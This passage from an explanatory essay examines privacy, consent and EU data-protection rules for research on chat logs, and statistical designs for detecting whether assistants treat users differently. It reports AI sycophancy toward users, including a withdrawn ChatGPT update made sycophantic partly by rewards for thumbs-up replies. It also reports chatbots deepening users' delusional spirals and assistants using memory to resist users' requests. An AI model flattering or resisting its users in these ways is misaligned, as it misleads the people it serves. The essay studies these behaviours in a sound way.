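The argument from users' ignorance is strongest for studies of how an assistant treats people, since users can rarely see this for themselves. It is weaker for other uses of the same data. Tamkin and colleagues mention that Clio can also help improve the product. Someone who would welcome a study of flattery might object to a study of what keeps people subscribing.

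### Objections that remain without a leak

An assistant may have to recognize that a user is lonely in order to answer her kindly. But a classifier that stores "lonely" beside her account number creates a record that outlasts the conversation. Even though no person has read her messages, the company then holds information about her that she never chose to give it. The company could later use that record to sell her something, or have to give it to a court.

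Some studies infer much more. For *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a model read all of a user's conversations together and summarized whether the person worked or studied, in what field and at what level. The software then used this profile to help sort the person's conversations, since a question about photosynthesis is probably homework if a pupil asks it and work if a biologist does. The researchers relied on terms of use that permit research with anonymized data, but their method required a description of each person.

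Even a simple statistic can depend on a guess about each user. OpenAI classified users' names as typically masculine or feminine and found that the share of feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by July 2025. Few people would mind this, and wrong guesses do little harm, but many more would mind if software guessed their illnesses or sexual orientation, even if the published statistics covered just as many users.

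People's expectations also matter. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) is a survey based on the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting where people disclosed it. For example, a patient expects a doctor to consult a specialist but not to call the patient's employer. In the survey, opinions about uses of chatbot conversations depended mainly on the conditions attached. Consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details all affected how appropriate a use seemed, but only consent and the removal of details significantly affected how much it worried people.

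The responses support companies' efforts to remove personal details, but they also suggest that doing so doesn't replace asking users for consent. Many respondents discussed sensitive subjects with ChatGPT despite their reservations, so a company can't treat continued use as approval.

A true finding about a group can also hurt its members. Tamkin and colleagues list this among Clio's risks, though they consider it unlikely. If a sound study found that people who write to an assistant in a certain minority language ask unusually often about debt, a lender might treat all speakers of that language as bad risks, including those who have never used an assistant. A larger minimum group size wouldn't prevent this harm, because it would only make the finding more reliable, and differential privacy wouldn't prevent it either. Somebody has to decide whether to publish, which can be hard because a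 charity might use the same result to offer debt advice in that language.

### Different ways of getting permission

In its work on emotional use, OpenAI got explicit consent from the people in the trial, but relied on its general data policy for the heavy voice users and did not ask them.

Asking for consent is more respectful, but it changes who takes part. Few of the trial's paid volunteers resembled the heaviest users in the platform study. Someone deeply attached to a chatbot might well refuse to let researchers examine the relationship. A researcher could argue for studying such people without asking, since a study of volunteers would miss them, but their likely refusal is also the best evidence that they would object.

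*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) connected people's use of the chatbot to facts from outside their chats. Its message sample came from logged-in adults who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, according to Sherwood News' *Here's how people are actually using ChatGPT*. The opt-out gave users some control, but leaving a training setting switched on is a weak form of consent to research. Many people probably never open the setting, and those who do are deciding about training rather than research.

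To compare how people with different jobs and levels of education used ChatGPT, the researchers used a data clean room, a restricted environment for combining datasets. According to HBS AI Institute's *Here’s What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*, an outside vendor held the data, and the researchers could run only pre-approved queries. The paper reports no result for a group of fewer than 100 users, and nobody on the research team had direct access to an individual's demographic data.

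Prior approval can also stop researchers from getting around the minimum by subtraction. If someone asked for a total for 101 nurses and then for the same group minus one nurse, a reviewer could refuse the second query. The clean room therefore protects users well from curious researchers, but it doesn't resolve a user's objection to the matching itself.

Anthropic Interviewer is a survey tool in Claude's consumer plans that invites people to share their views and experiences. For sessions since March 23, 2026, Anthropic may combine someone's answers with "aggregated, privacy-preserving summaries of your Claude usage data". If someone takes part in several studies, Anthropic may also analyze their answers together to see how their views change. Anthropic used this kind of matching in its study of wellbeing among Claude users.

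These terms are more specific than a general privacy policy, but the phrase about summaries is ambiguous. It could mean that Anthropic sorts interviewees into groups and summarizes each group's use of Claude, or that software summarizes the beekeeper's own chats and attaches the result to her interview. The second would be far more useful for studying per-user divergence, because researchers could check whether people who call Claude honest are the ones it corrects. But it would also create a record about one person, which most readers wouldn't call aggregated.

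The interviews have less protection than ordinary chats in a Clio study. Anthropic's staff can read them if their work requires it. The company may also share them with outside researchers or journalists, depending on what participants chose during the session.

Data shared with full consent can still be highly revealing. A separate study with a similar title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), recruited people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who agreed to share their complete ChatGPT histories. Software on their own devices removed names and contact details before the upload, and participants could withdraw later. But the histories cover several years and come with each person's age, gender and country, so a combination of life events can still identify someone. Participants had agreed to the use of their data for research but not to its publication, so the researchers plan to give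 academics access to only part of it, under an agreement that forbids re-identification.

Users' consent also doesn't cover the other people they write about. If the beekeeper donated her chat history, researchers would receive her complaints about the council's clerk, who hadn't consented.

### When the same tool serves enforcement

A person might accept research on their chats because it can't affect them personally, but Anthropic's safety version of Clio can. It omits the minimum group sizes and the automated privacy audit, and a small number of authorized staff can trace its results to accounts. The published research excludes business customers who build on Claude, but the safety version covers some of their traffic.

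When a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of the Trust and Safety team read flagged conversations in a secure environment and decide what to do. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Anthropic did not automatically ban anyone based on a cluster alone.

In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a coordinated network, and Anthropic removed the accounts. It also removed accounts that used an identical complex prompt for sexual role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude. A tool that ignored who wrote each conversation would have missed the keyword network, so linking conversations to accounts was clearly justified in this case.

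Enforcement can also expose people who have done nothing wrong. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic ran Clio on conversations about American politics. Some clusters led Anthropic to run Clio again, read a limited number of conversations and remove accounts, mostly for campaign work that its policies forbid. Other clusters contained ordinary questions about how the political system works. The people who asked them also had their conversations included in an analysis that staff could trace to them.

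Clio has also protected users from unfair suspicion. Anthropic compared its safety classifiers with Claude's ratings of how harmful conversations were, and found that the classifiers often flagged harmless ones. These included requests for résumé help, security-related programming questions, and discussions of combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

People still read Claude conversations in several situations. A small number of employees can open them to enforce the usage policy or audit safety systems. Clio's "traces" feature lets staff with an authorized business need see example conversations behind a cluster. Reviewers also read some real chats to check Clio's accuracy. Anthropic's promise that employees get no access to raw conversations therefore applies to research runs, but not to all the work done to check that Clio's results are reliable.

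Even research matches conversations to accounts, so it differs from enforcement mostly in its rules about access and purpose. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a tool like Clio could threaten privacy or civil liberties if misused. Civil society groups they consulted also raised the question of government access to data.

A study of per-user divergence would increase this risk because it would produce a history of labels for each account. If the labels showed that a user was becoming severely dependent on Claude, a promise never to study individuals would prevent the research team from acting. The user might be grateful for help, or horrified that anyone knew. A company should decide how to handle such cases before it builds these records, and tell users what it decided, because the promise will be much harder to keep once the company knows that someone is in danger.

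### When European regulators consider a result anonymous

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted draft guidance on how to distinguish the two. The public could comment until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), so the final version may differ.

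Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), information is anonymous if it doesn't relate to a person, or if nobody relevant could identify the person it relates to by means they are reasonably likely to use. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it doesn't have to be zero.

Data can identify someone without naming them if it distinguishes them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. An ID number can do this, so labels like those in OpenAI's voice study would be personal data for OpenAI wherever the GDPR applies, even though they contain no text from the chats.

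The same information can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another. A cluster description may be anonymous for members of the public who have nothing to connect it to. It is less obvious whether results that stay inside Anthropic are anonymous, because the company also holds the original conversations.

Totals are not automatically anonymous either. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them, who make up one team, together earn €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

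The EDPB recommends checking whether data is anonymous with the isolation, linkage and inference tests that Anthropic adopted for its 2026 pilot. Data that passes all three is safely anonymous. If a dataset fails one, it may still be anonymous, but the organization has to investigate further.

The draft is relevant to the dispute over planted conversations. Anthropic argues that the attack takes far more effort than it is worth. The EDPB warns against relying on a lack of motivation, because motives are hard to assess and can change. But it lets organizations weigh the value of the information against the cost of obtaining it, so Anthropic's argument is more persuasive as a point about cost than about motivation. The EDPB also names neighbors and rogue employees among the people organizations may need to consider, but the pilot's threat model left out Anthropic's own staff.

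Researchers can test whether an inference about a person depends on that person's records by producing the result with and without them. If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from knowledge about people in general. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's records can change the result.

This also shows why anonymity doesn't prevent harm to groups. The EDPB describes a bank that learns from anonymized records that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay loans, then judges a new applicant to be high-risk. The conclusion about the applicant is personal data, but the records can remain anonymous. A study could likewise pass the anonymity test and still reveal debt problems among speakers of a minority language.

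### Why the earlier steps need a legal basis

Software that reads the beekeeper's letter handles personal data, even if it keeps only a "yes" or "no". The EDPB therefore requires a legal basis for the anonymization itself. This could be her consent, or the company's legitimate interest if her own interests and rights don't override it.

A company that relies on legitimate interest has a better case if it anonymizes the data immediately and deletes the original. Chatbot companies rarely get the full benefit of this, because they usually keep conversations so that users can return to them. They also have to tell users that they will anonymize their personal data, and they must not call the result anonymous or "de-identified" if somebody could still identify the people in it.

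Regulators presume that scientific research is compatible with the purpose for which an organization first collected the data, according to the EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026), a factsheet on draft guidelines. The organization still needs a legal basis and safeguards, and the work has to be real research. Among other things, it should follow a method, allow others to verify it, and have some independence. The EDPB contrasts such research with internal data analytics.

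The case for this treatment would be reasonable for Anthropic's published studies, which explain their methods and add to public knowledge. It would be much weaker for an unpublished run to help plan new features. Researchers who study their own employer's product may find it difficult to be independent, so the pilot with outside groups should help.

Agreeing to join a study is different from consenting to data processing under the GDPR. Researchers may need participants' agreement for ethical reasons but process their data on another legal basis. If researchers can't predict every future project, they can ask for broad consent to an area of research and add stricter safeguards. In the EDPB's example, a group of hospitals has an ethics committee review each new project and limits the consent to five years. A chatbot company could ask its users for broad consent with similar safeguards, or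 ask them again before each study.

The GDPR generally prohibits the use of data about health, religion, political opinions and other sensitive subjects unless one of the exemptions in Article 9(2) applies, such as explicit consent or certain kinds of research. According to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research*, medical researchers who rely on legitimate interest to use health data also need one of these exemptions.

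The rules on sensitive data are a practical problem for any large random sample of chats. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, roughly 10,000 conversations were about health and wellness. The EU's highest court has ruled that an organization must treat a mixed dataset as sensitive if it can't process the sensitive parts separately. Removing the health conversations first would not entirely solve this, because a classifier would have to process the conversations to identify those about someone's illness.

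People can also ask an organization to erase their data. A researcher may refuse if erasing it would seriously impair the study, but that would be hard to show for one user among a million. If the beekeeper asked OpenAI to delete a history of labels about her, the totals would hardly change.

Researchers who study per-user divergence need to know which conversations belong to the same person, but they seldom need to know who that person is. They can replace account numbers with random codes and store the key separately, as the EDPB recommends when research can't use anonymous data. The coded conversations would still be personal data for the company that holds the key. It would need a legal basis to analyze them, and an exemption to analyze any that reveal an illness.

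## What each design can show about differences between users

Even with its users' consent and a legal basis for linking their conversations, a company can choose a study design that cannot detect whether the assistant treats some users differently from others. A design's ability to detect this depends a lot on how many conversations it uses from each person.

### One conversation per user, or two

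Suppose each user has a personal rate p, the chance that the assistant flatters them in any one conversation. An analyst can see only whether a particular conversation was flattering, not p itself.

If the analyst picks users at random and takes one conversation from each, the expected share of flattering conversations is E[p], the average of p. The analyst can't learn anything else about p from this sample, however large it is.

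A second conversation supplies the missing information. If a user's two conversations are independent once p is fixed, the assistant flatters that user in both with probability p². Across all users, the expected share with two flattering conversations is

E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance of p, a measure of how much the rates spread out around their average. Subtracting E[p]² from this share gives the covariance of the two answers, so the covariance equals the variance of p.

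In world A, where the assistant flatters everyone 1% of the time, a sample of 10,000 users would include about one who was flattered in both conversations. In world B, where it always flatters 1% of users and never flatters anyone else, the sample would include about 100.

This pair count is an aggregate. The company could publish how many users had zero, one or two flattering conversations, and nobody would need to read a chat or see an individual's record. Each user is counted in only one of these three totals, so adding a little random noise would protect users' privacy without hiding a difference this large.

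With two conversations per user, researchers can estimate how much the rates vary between users, but not the shape of the distribution. Suppose the assistant flatters 5% of users in a fifth of their conversations and never flatters the rest. The average rate is 1%, and both conversations are flattering for 1 user in 500. The figures would be almost the same if it always flattered 1 user in 520 and flattered everybody else about 0.8% of the time. A third conversation per user would distinguish the two cases, because all three would be flattering for 1 user in 2,500 in the first case and about 1 in 520 in the second.

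The calculation assumes that nothing except p connects a user's two conversations. Two chats on the same afternoon about the same quarrel would break that assumption and make the spread look larger than it is. Choosing conversations several weeks apart reduces this problem and fits the definition of per-user divergence, which covers only lasting differences.

Classifier errors also distort the measured spread between users. If a classifier catches a share s of flattering conversations and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the covariance it produces is (s − f)² × Var(p). With s at 80% and f at 1%, the analyst would see only 62% of the true variance. Random errors therefore hide some of the spread, but errors that recur for the same user exaggerate it. For example, if the classifier mistakes ordinary politeness in one user's dialect for flattery, it will repeatedly flag that user's chats,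 and the assistant will appear to flatter that user more than it does.

Companies may already have suitable samples. Anthropic studied how people use its programming tool in a sample of about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. The sample contains at least 165,000 pairs of sessions from the same person, however the sessions are distributed among users. Anthropic could count how often a behavior appears in both sessions of a pair without collecting more conversations, although its software would have to keep track of which person each session came from until it finished counting.

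### How the main studies compare

The table compares what the main studies sampled, linked and labeled, and what follows from each about differences between users.

| Study | Unit sampled | Conversations linked by user? | Assistant labeled separately? | Memory status reported? | What readers see | What follows about per-user divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues, overview of Claude use | Conversations | Only to check minimum group sizes | Only if a facet asks | No | Cluster descriptions and counts | Nothing beyond averages for kinds of conversation |
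| Phang and colleagues, voice users | Heavy users and a random comparison group | Yes | Yes | No | Group averages, rankings, trends | The assistant's behavior varies between users, for unknown reasons |
| Fang and colleagues, 28-day trial | Consenting volunteers | Yes | Yes | No, participants could choose | Averages for each condition | Different hidden instructions make the assistant treat similar users differently |
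| OpenAI, weekly distress estimates | Users and messages | At least within a week | Yes, in separate tests | No | Shares of users and messages | How many users show signs of distress, not how ChatGPT treats them |
| Huang and colleagues, values | Conversations | No | Yes | No | Frequencies of values | Average differences between tasks |
| Anthropic, personal guidance | One conversation per user | Only to remove repeats | Yes | No | Rates by topic | Average flattery, not its spread |
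| Sharma and colleagues, disempowerment | Conversations | No | Partly | No | Rates and cluster descriptions | How common risky conversations are, not how many people have them |
| Anthropic, pilot with outside groups | Conversations | Only to check minimum group sizes | In some facets | No | Cluster descriptions and counts | Which behaviors occur in the same conversation |
| Tucker-Ray and colleagues, Gemini images | Conversations | No | No, requests only | No | Statistics with added noise | Nothing |

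The voice study comes closest to measuring the spread of p, because its researchers calculated the share of each heavy user's conversations that triggered each classifier. None of the studies compares an assistant's behavior with memory on and off.

### Why users' rates differ

Suppose a pair count does show that an assistant flatters some users much more often than others. It may still be treating everyone alike.

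Differences in topic alone could make sycophancy rates vary noticeably between users. In the guidance study, Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships, which made up 12% of the sample, and the published figures imply a rate of about 7% for the rest. In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 users with two conversations each, 12% of users ask only about relationships, the others never do, and Claude responds in the same way to anyone who raises a given subject. Claude would be sycophantic in both conversations with about 116 users, compared with 81 if every user had the same 9% rate. An analyst who expected 81 might wrongly conclude that Claude treats users differently even when they raise the same subject.

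People also bring their own habits to a conversation. *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on personalized models, scored how participants wrote to several versions of an assistant, including how much they disclosed about themselves. Average disclosure scores barely differed between versions, ranging from 2.48 to 2.63, but varied much more with the kind of conversation, from 1.80 in unguided chats to 2.88 in chats about values. The researchers conclude that users' behavior depends largely on the person, not the model. If so, two people may keep getting different replies from the same assistant because they write to it differently.

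Settings are harder to interpret because people choose them. Someone who wants encouragement may ask for it in custom instructions. Someone who leaves memory on may like to confide in a chatbot, and would get more reassurance even if it remembered nothing. A simple comparison of users with and without memory would confuse the effect of the feature with existing differences between the two groups.

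### Matching users who ask for similar things

One remedy is to compare users whose requests were alike. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using statistical adjustment in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*. They collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people who consented to share their ChatGPT histories and filled in a standard questionnaire about depressive symptoms. Of these, 195 people reached the threshold for moderate symptoms. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, rated ChatGPT's replies for sycophancy, mainly in conversations about health and mental health.

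ChatGPT agreed uncritically slightly more often with people who had more symptoms, averaging 1.58 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.42 for the others. After the researchers adjusted for the topic, the model, the date and several characteristics of the user, the estimated gap shrank to 0.06, which is not statistically significant. They conclude that ChatGPT is generally not more sycophantic toward people with more symptoms, but that these people more often bring it problems that invite validation.

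That explanation is plausible, but the data don't rule out a real difference in treatment. The adjusted gap has a standard error of 0.066, so the true value could be anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.19, a range that includes the original gap of 0.16. The original comparison also gave equal weight to each participant, while the adjusted one gave equal weight to each conversation, so the change in the gap may not be due to topics alone.

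Adjustment can also remove part of what an analyst is looking for. If ChatGPT's warmth encourages a lonely person to talk about loneliness more often, the topic is partly a result of how ChatGPT has treated that person. Comparing only conversations on the same topic would hide that effect.

Equal treatment is not always good, either. ChatGPT recommended professional help in 16.0% of health-related exchanges with people who had fewer symptoms and 16.9% of those with people who had more. Yet people with more symptoms sought support in 11.3% of their conversations, about twice as often as people with fewer. Sehgal and colleagues point out that someone who keeps returning for support may look ordinary in any single exchange. An assistant that considered their history might reasonably suggest outside help to them more often, a difference in treatment that many people would welcome.

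Comparing two large groups can miss a few people in either group whom the assistant treats oddly. An analyst could combine matching with pair counts by taking two relationship conversations from each user and checking how often both were flattering. If every user had the same 25% rate of flattering conversations, both would be flattering for 6.25% of users. A higher figure would mean that users' rates differ even within this topic, though users might be bringing different kinds of relationship problems.

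### Comparing users before and after memory

A memory feature offers a different comparison because it starts to affect a person's chats at a particular time, which researchers can sometimes find without the company's help. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT data that 80 people had obtained under the GDPR and then donated. Whenever ChatGPT saved a memory, it called a dedicated tool, and the call appeared in the exported conversation. By searching for these calls, the researchers recovered 2,050 memories from 65 participants. They studied what the memories contained, but the same records would let someone compare ChatGPT's replies to a person before and after it stored a particular fact.

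Such a comparison can confuse the effect of a saved memory with a change in the user. ChatGPT might save a memory about the beekeeper's dispute just as the dispute starts to take over her life. If its later replies are more sympathetic, the cause may be the memory, or it may be that she has become more upset. The export also lists what ChatGPT saved without showing which memories shaped a given reply.

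A comparison group helps separate a feature's effect from changes that affect everyone. Suppose a company introduces memory in one country three months before another. If flattery rises from 9% to 12% of conversations in the first country and from 9% to 11% in the second during those months, the best estimate of memory's effect is one percentage point, not three. This assumes that flattery would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries, which might not be true if, for example, a new school year began in only one of them.

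The effect of memory can be hard to isolate when an update changes several things at once. OpenAI said the sycophantic update it withdrew in spring 2025 combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI said that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change rewarded the model during training for replies that got a thumbs up, and OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Comparing ChatGPT before and after the update would therefore show the combined effect of all these changes.

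OpenAI reported that memory had contributed in some cases, but not how many there were or which users they involved. Separate pair counts for users with memory on and off would have indicated whether the cases were concentrated among a few people.

### Randomizing memory

OpenAI had run an A/B test before the release, giving the new version to a random group of users and comparing them with others who still had the old one. The company looked at thumbs up and down, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use, but later acknowledged that these signals didn't show sycophancy in enough detail. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but somebody still has to label the behavior being studied. The test also compared whole versions of the model, so it couldn't isolate the effect of memory.

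In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind randomized chatbot memory. The 992 consenting participants talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, a second group's received a profile based on a survey they had filled in beforehand, and a third group's received no personal information. Participants in the first two groups rated their chatbots as considerably more personalized than those in the third group did.

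Most outcomes did not depend on memory. People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and considered it more competent and useful, at about the same pace. Memory did not significantly change how appropriate people found its replies or how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it in a test of overreliance. Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial in which access to past chats had no effect on how appealing people found an AI or on their social and emotional health, but made them see it more as a friend than a tool.

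These results are reassuring about how memory affects users within a week. They show less about how the chatbot treated participants, because the main outcomes were participants' own attitudes and behavior. The chatbot could have become more flattering without participants finding its replies less appropriate.

After the first session, people in the memory group reported that they were less likely to take the chatbot's advice than people whose chatbot had no memory, even though there was no earlier session for the chatbot to remember. The researchers suggest that the cause may be the instructions about personalization, which only the personalized versions received. A trial meant to isolate the effect of memory should therefore give every version the same instructions and vary only what it remembers. The comparison version could have an empty memory or another person's memory.

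Memory may also change what people ask. The number of personal details in participants' messages rose faster in the memory group than in the group without memory, although this result was exploratory. If it holds, the two groups' requests would be alike at the start of a trial but not at the end. The trial would still measure memory's total effect on the assistant's behavior, but not how much of that effect came from changes in what users wrote, which the definition of per-user divergence excludes.

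An average can miss what memory does to a small minority. If memory made the chatbot treat 1% of people very differently, a group of about 330, like those in this trial, would contain about three of them. A much larger trial could publish a pair count for each group, as in this invented example with 10,000 people in each:

| Flattering conversations out of two | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
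| None | 8,316 people | 8,300 people |
| One | 1,568 people | 1,400 people |
| Both | 116 people | 300 people |

With memory, average flattery rises only from 9% to 10%, but the standard deviation of users' rates rises from about 6 percentage points to 14. Because memory was assigned at random, differences in users' initial interests can't explain the wider spread.

Comparing the average and spread of users' rates with and without memory would still miss some changes. If memory raised the rate from 5% to 15% for half of users and lowered it from 15% to 5% for the other half, the average and spread would stay the same. To detect this, researchers could turn memory on for each person in some weeks and off in others, in random order.

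### Asking everyone the same question

Jain and colleagues avoided differences in requests by putting the same ten personal dilemmas to models on behalf of each of their 38 participants. They did this both with the full text of each person's two weeks of chats and with the short memory profile they had made from those chats.

The full history had much less effect than the profile. It raised the rate of replies that found no fault with the user by 2 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 4 for GPT 4.1 Mini and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 16 to 45 points for the profile. The profile can't have contained more information about the person than the chats it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize, which accompanied the profile, mattered more than the information. Llama 4 Scout was an exception. Its rate rose 25 points with the full history and did not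 change significantly with the profile.

The increases had no significant association with participants' gender or politics, or with how well the model understood their personality. The study is therefore better evidence that memory can make models more agreeable on average than that it makes them favor certain people. The researchers generated 30 replies per person for each model and type of context, so an individual's rate could easily be off by 18 points in either direction, and small differences between people would be hard to detect.

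Other tests with invented users also suggest that memory makes assistants more sycophantic in general. In one *PersistBench* check, five models answered 200 questions with and without stored memories. Sycophancy fell substantially for all five without the memories, though it still appeared in roughly 30% of cases. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalization, found that memory made replies more deferential for users with very different backgrounds and interests. If memory adds the same 5 percentage points to everyone's rate of sycophancy, the only new difference is between users with memory on and users with it off.

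Jain and colleagues found a clearer sign of individual treatment in political explanations. Participants read two explanations of a policy, one written with their chat history and one without, and rated how closely each matched their own views. On average, the history made no significant difference to the ratings. But participants rated the two explanations differently 48% of the time, so the history may have moved some explanations closer to participants' views and others further away. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because a model writes something different each time. We can't tell how many, because participants did not compare two explanations that were both written without their history.

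The explanations moved closer to people's views when the model had inferred those views correctly. For each one-point increase in participants' ratings of how accurately the model understood their politics, the match improved by 0.20 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini, on a four-point scale. Two people could therefore ask the same neutral question and each get an answer that leans toward their own politics. If a memory feature carried this effect into later chats, the result would be per-user divergence.

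### Detailed histories of a few people

Some researchers start with people who have already had a bad experience. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzed about 391,000 messages from 19 people whose conversations with chatbots had involved delusional thinking. Around half of the logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. The median conversation had 14 messages but the average was about 82, so a small number of very long conversations must contain a large share of the messages.

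Logs like these can show how an assistant's behavior develops with one person, which a random sample of separate chats can't. But they don't show how common the pattern is, or whether other users who wrote similar things received similar replies.

Public complaints can suggest what to look for. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) collected 118 reports of an assistant using its shared history with a user to resist a request or a change of direction. Of these, 109 came from screening 7,786 search results and nine came from a separate set. The study contrasts them with cases in which users had asked for continuity. One researcher's reading of online complaints can't establish how often the resistance occurs or even that memory caused it, but a company could write a classifier for the behavior and count how many users it affects.

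### What each remedy costs in privacy

Matching requires the most knowledge of what people asked. To judge whether Claude was unusually kind about the beekeeper's weak argument, an analyst must compare her with other users who made arguments of similar quality on similar subjects. The more closely a category fits her letter, the fewer people share it and the easier she is to identify. A broad category such as legal questions would protect her better but leave more of the difference in treatment unexplained. Companies can also match users in records they already hold, without asking anyone.

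A before-and-after comparison needs less detail about each request but a longer history of each person. It may also need the memories themselves, which are often sensitive. Dash and colleagues had a model label the memories they recovered, and it found personal data in 28% of them. ChatGPT had stored health information for 35% of the participants. It had created 96% of the memories without any request that the researchers could detect, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that the share was 95% among 7,051 memory updates. People who agree to give researchers their memories may therefore not know what those memories contain. Recording only the date someone turned memory on would expose much less, but researchers couldn't then tell which kinds of memories changed the assistant's behavior.

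Donated histories have the clearest permission and often the most revealing contents. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people gave researchers their conversations after learning about the risks. They could also include files with their name, phone number and email address. Consent makes it acceptable for researchers to read conversations. Before the main DeepMind trial, for example, the researchers read chats from a pilot with 119 people and noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotion in a conversation, so they changed its instructions. An automated count would have missed this unless someone had written a classifier for it.

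Randomizing memory requires the least information about each person. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so the analyst doesn't have to know what anyone was interested in. For the invented trial above, the software could label two conversations per person, add one to the matching total and delete the labels. But participants would give up some control, because half of them would lose a feature they might want or get one they might not want.

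A shared test question could reduce the exposure further. Jain and colleagues suggest field studies in which people use their own accounts to give the assistant test prompts, so that it answers with whatever it remembers about them. Participants could then send researchers the reply, or just a label for it, without sharing their histories. The reply might still reveal something the assistant remembered, and a test question covers only the behavior it was written to detect.

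Both of these designs depend on volunteers. After the 2025 failure, OpenAI planned to add a testing phase for some updates, in which users who opt in try a model before its release. Such a phase could include a randomized test of memory with the participants' consent. But people who sign up to try unfinished models are probably more experienced and curious than most users, and the people most attached to their assistant might not want to risk a month without its memory of them.
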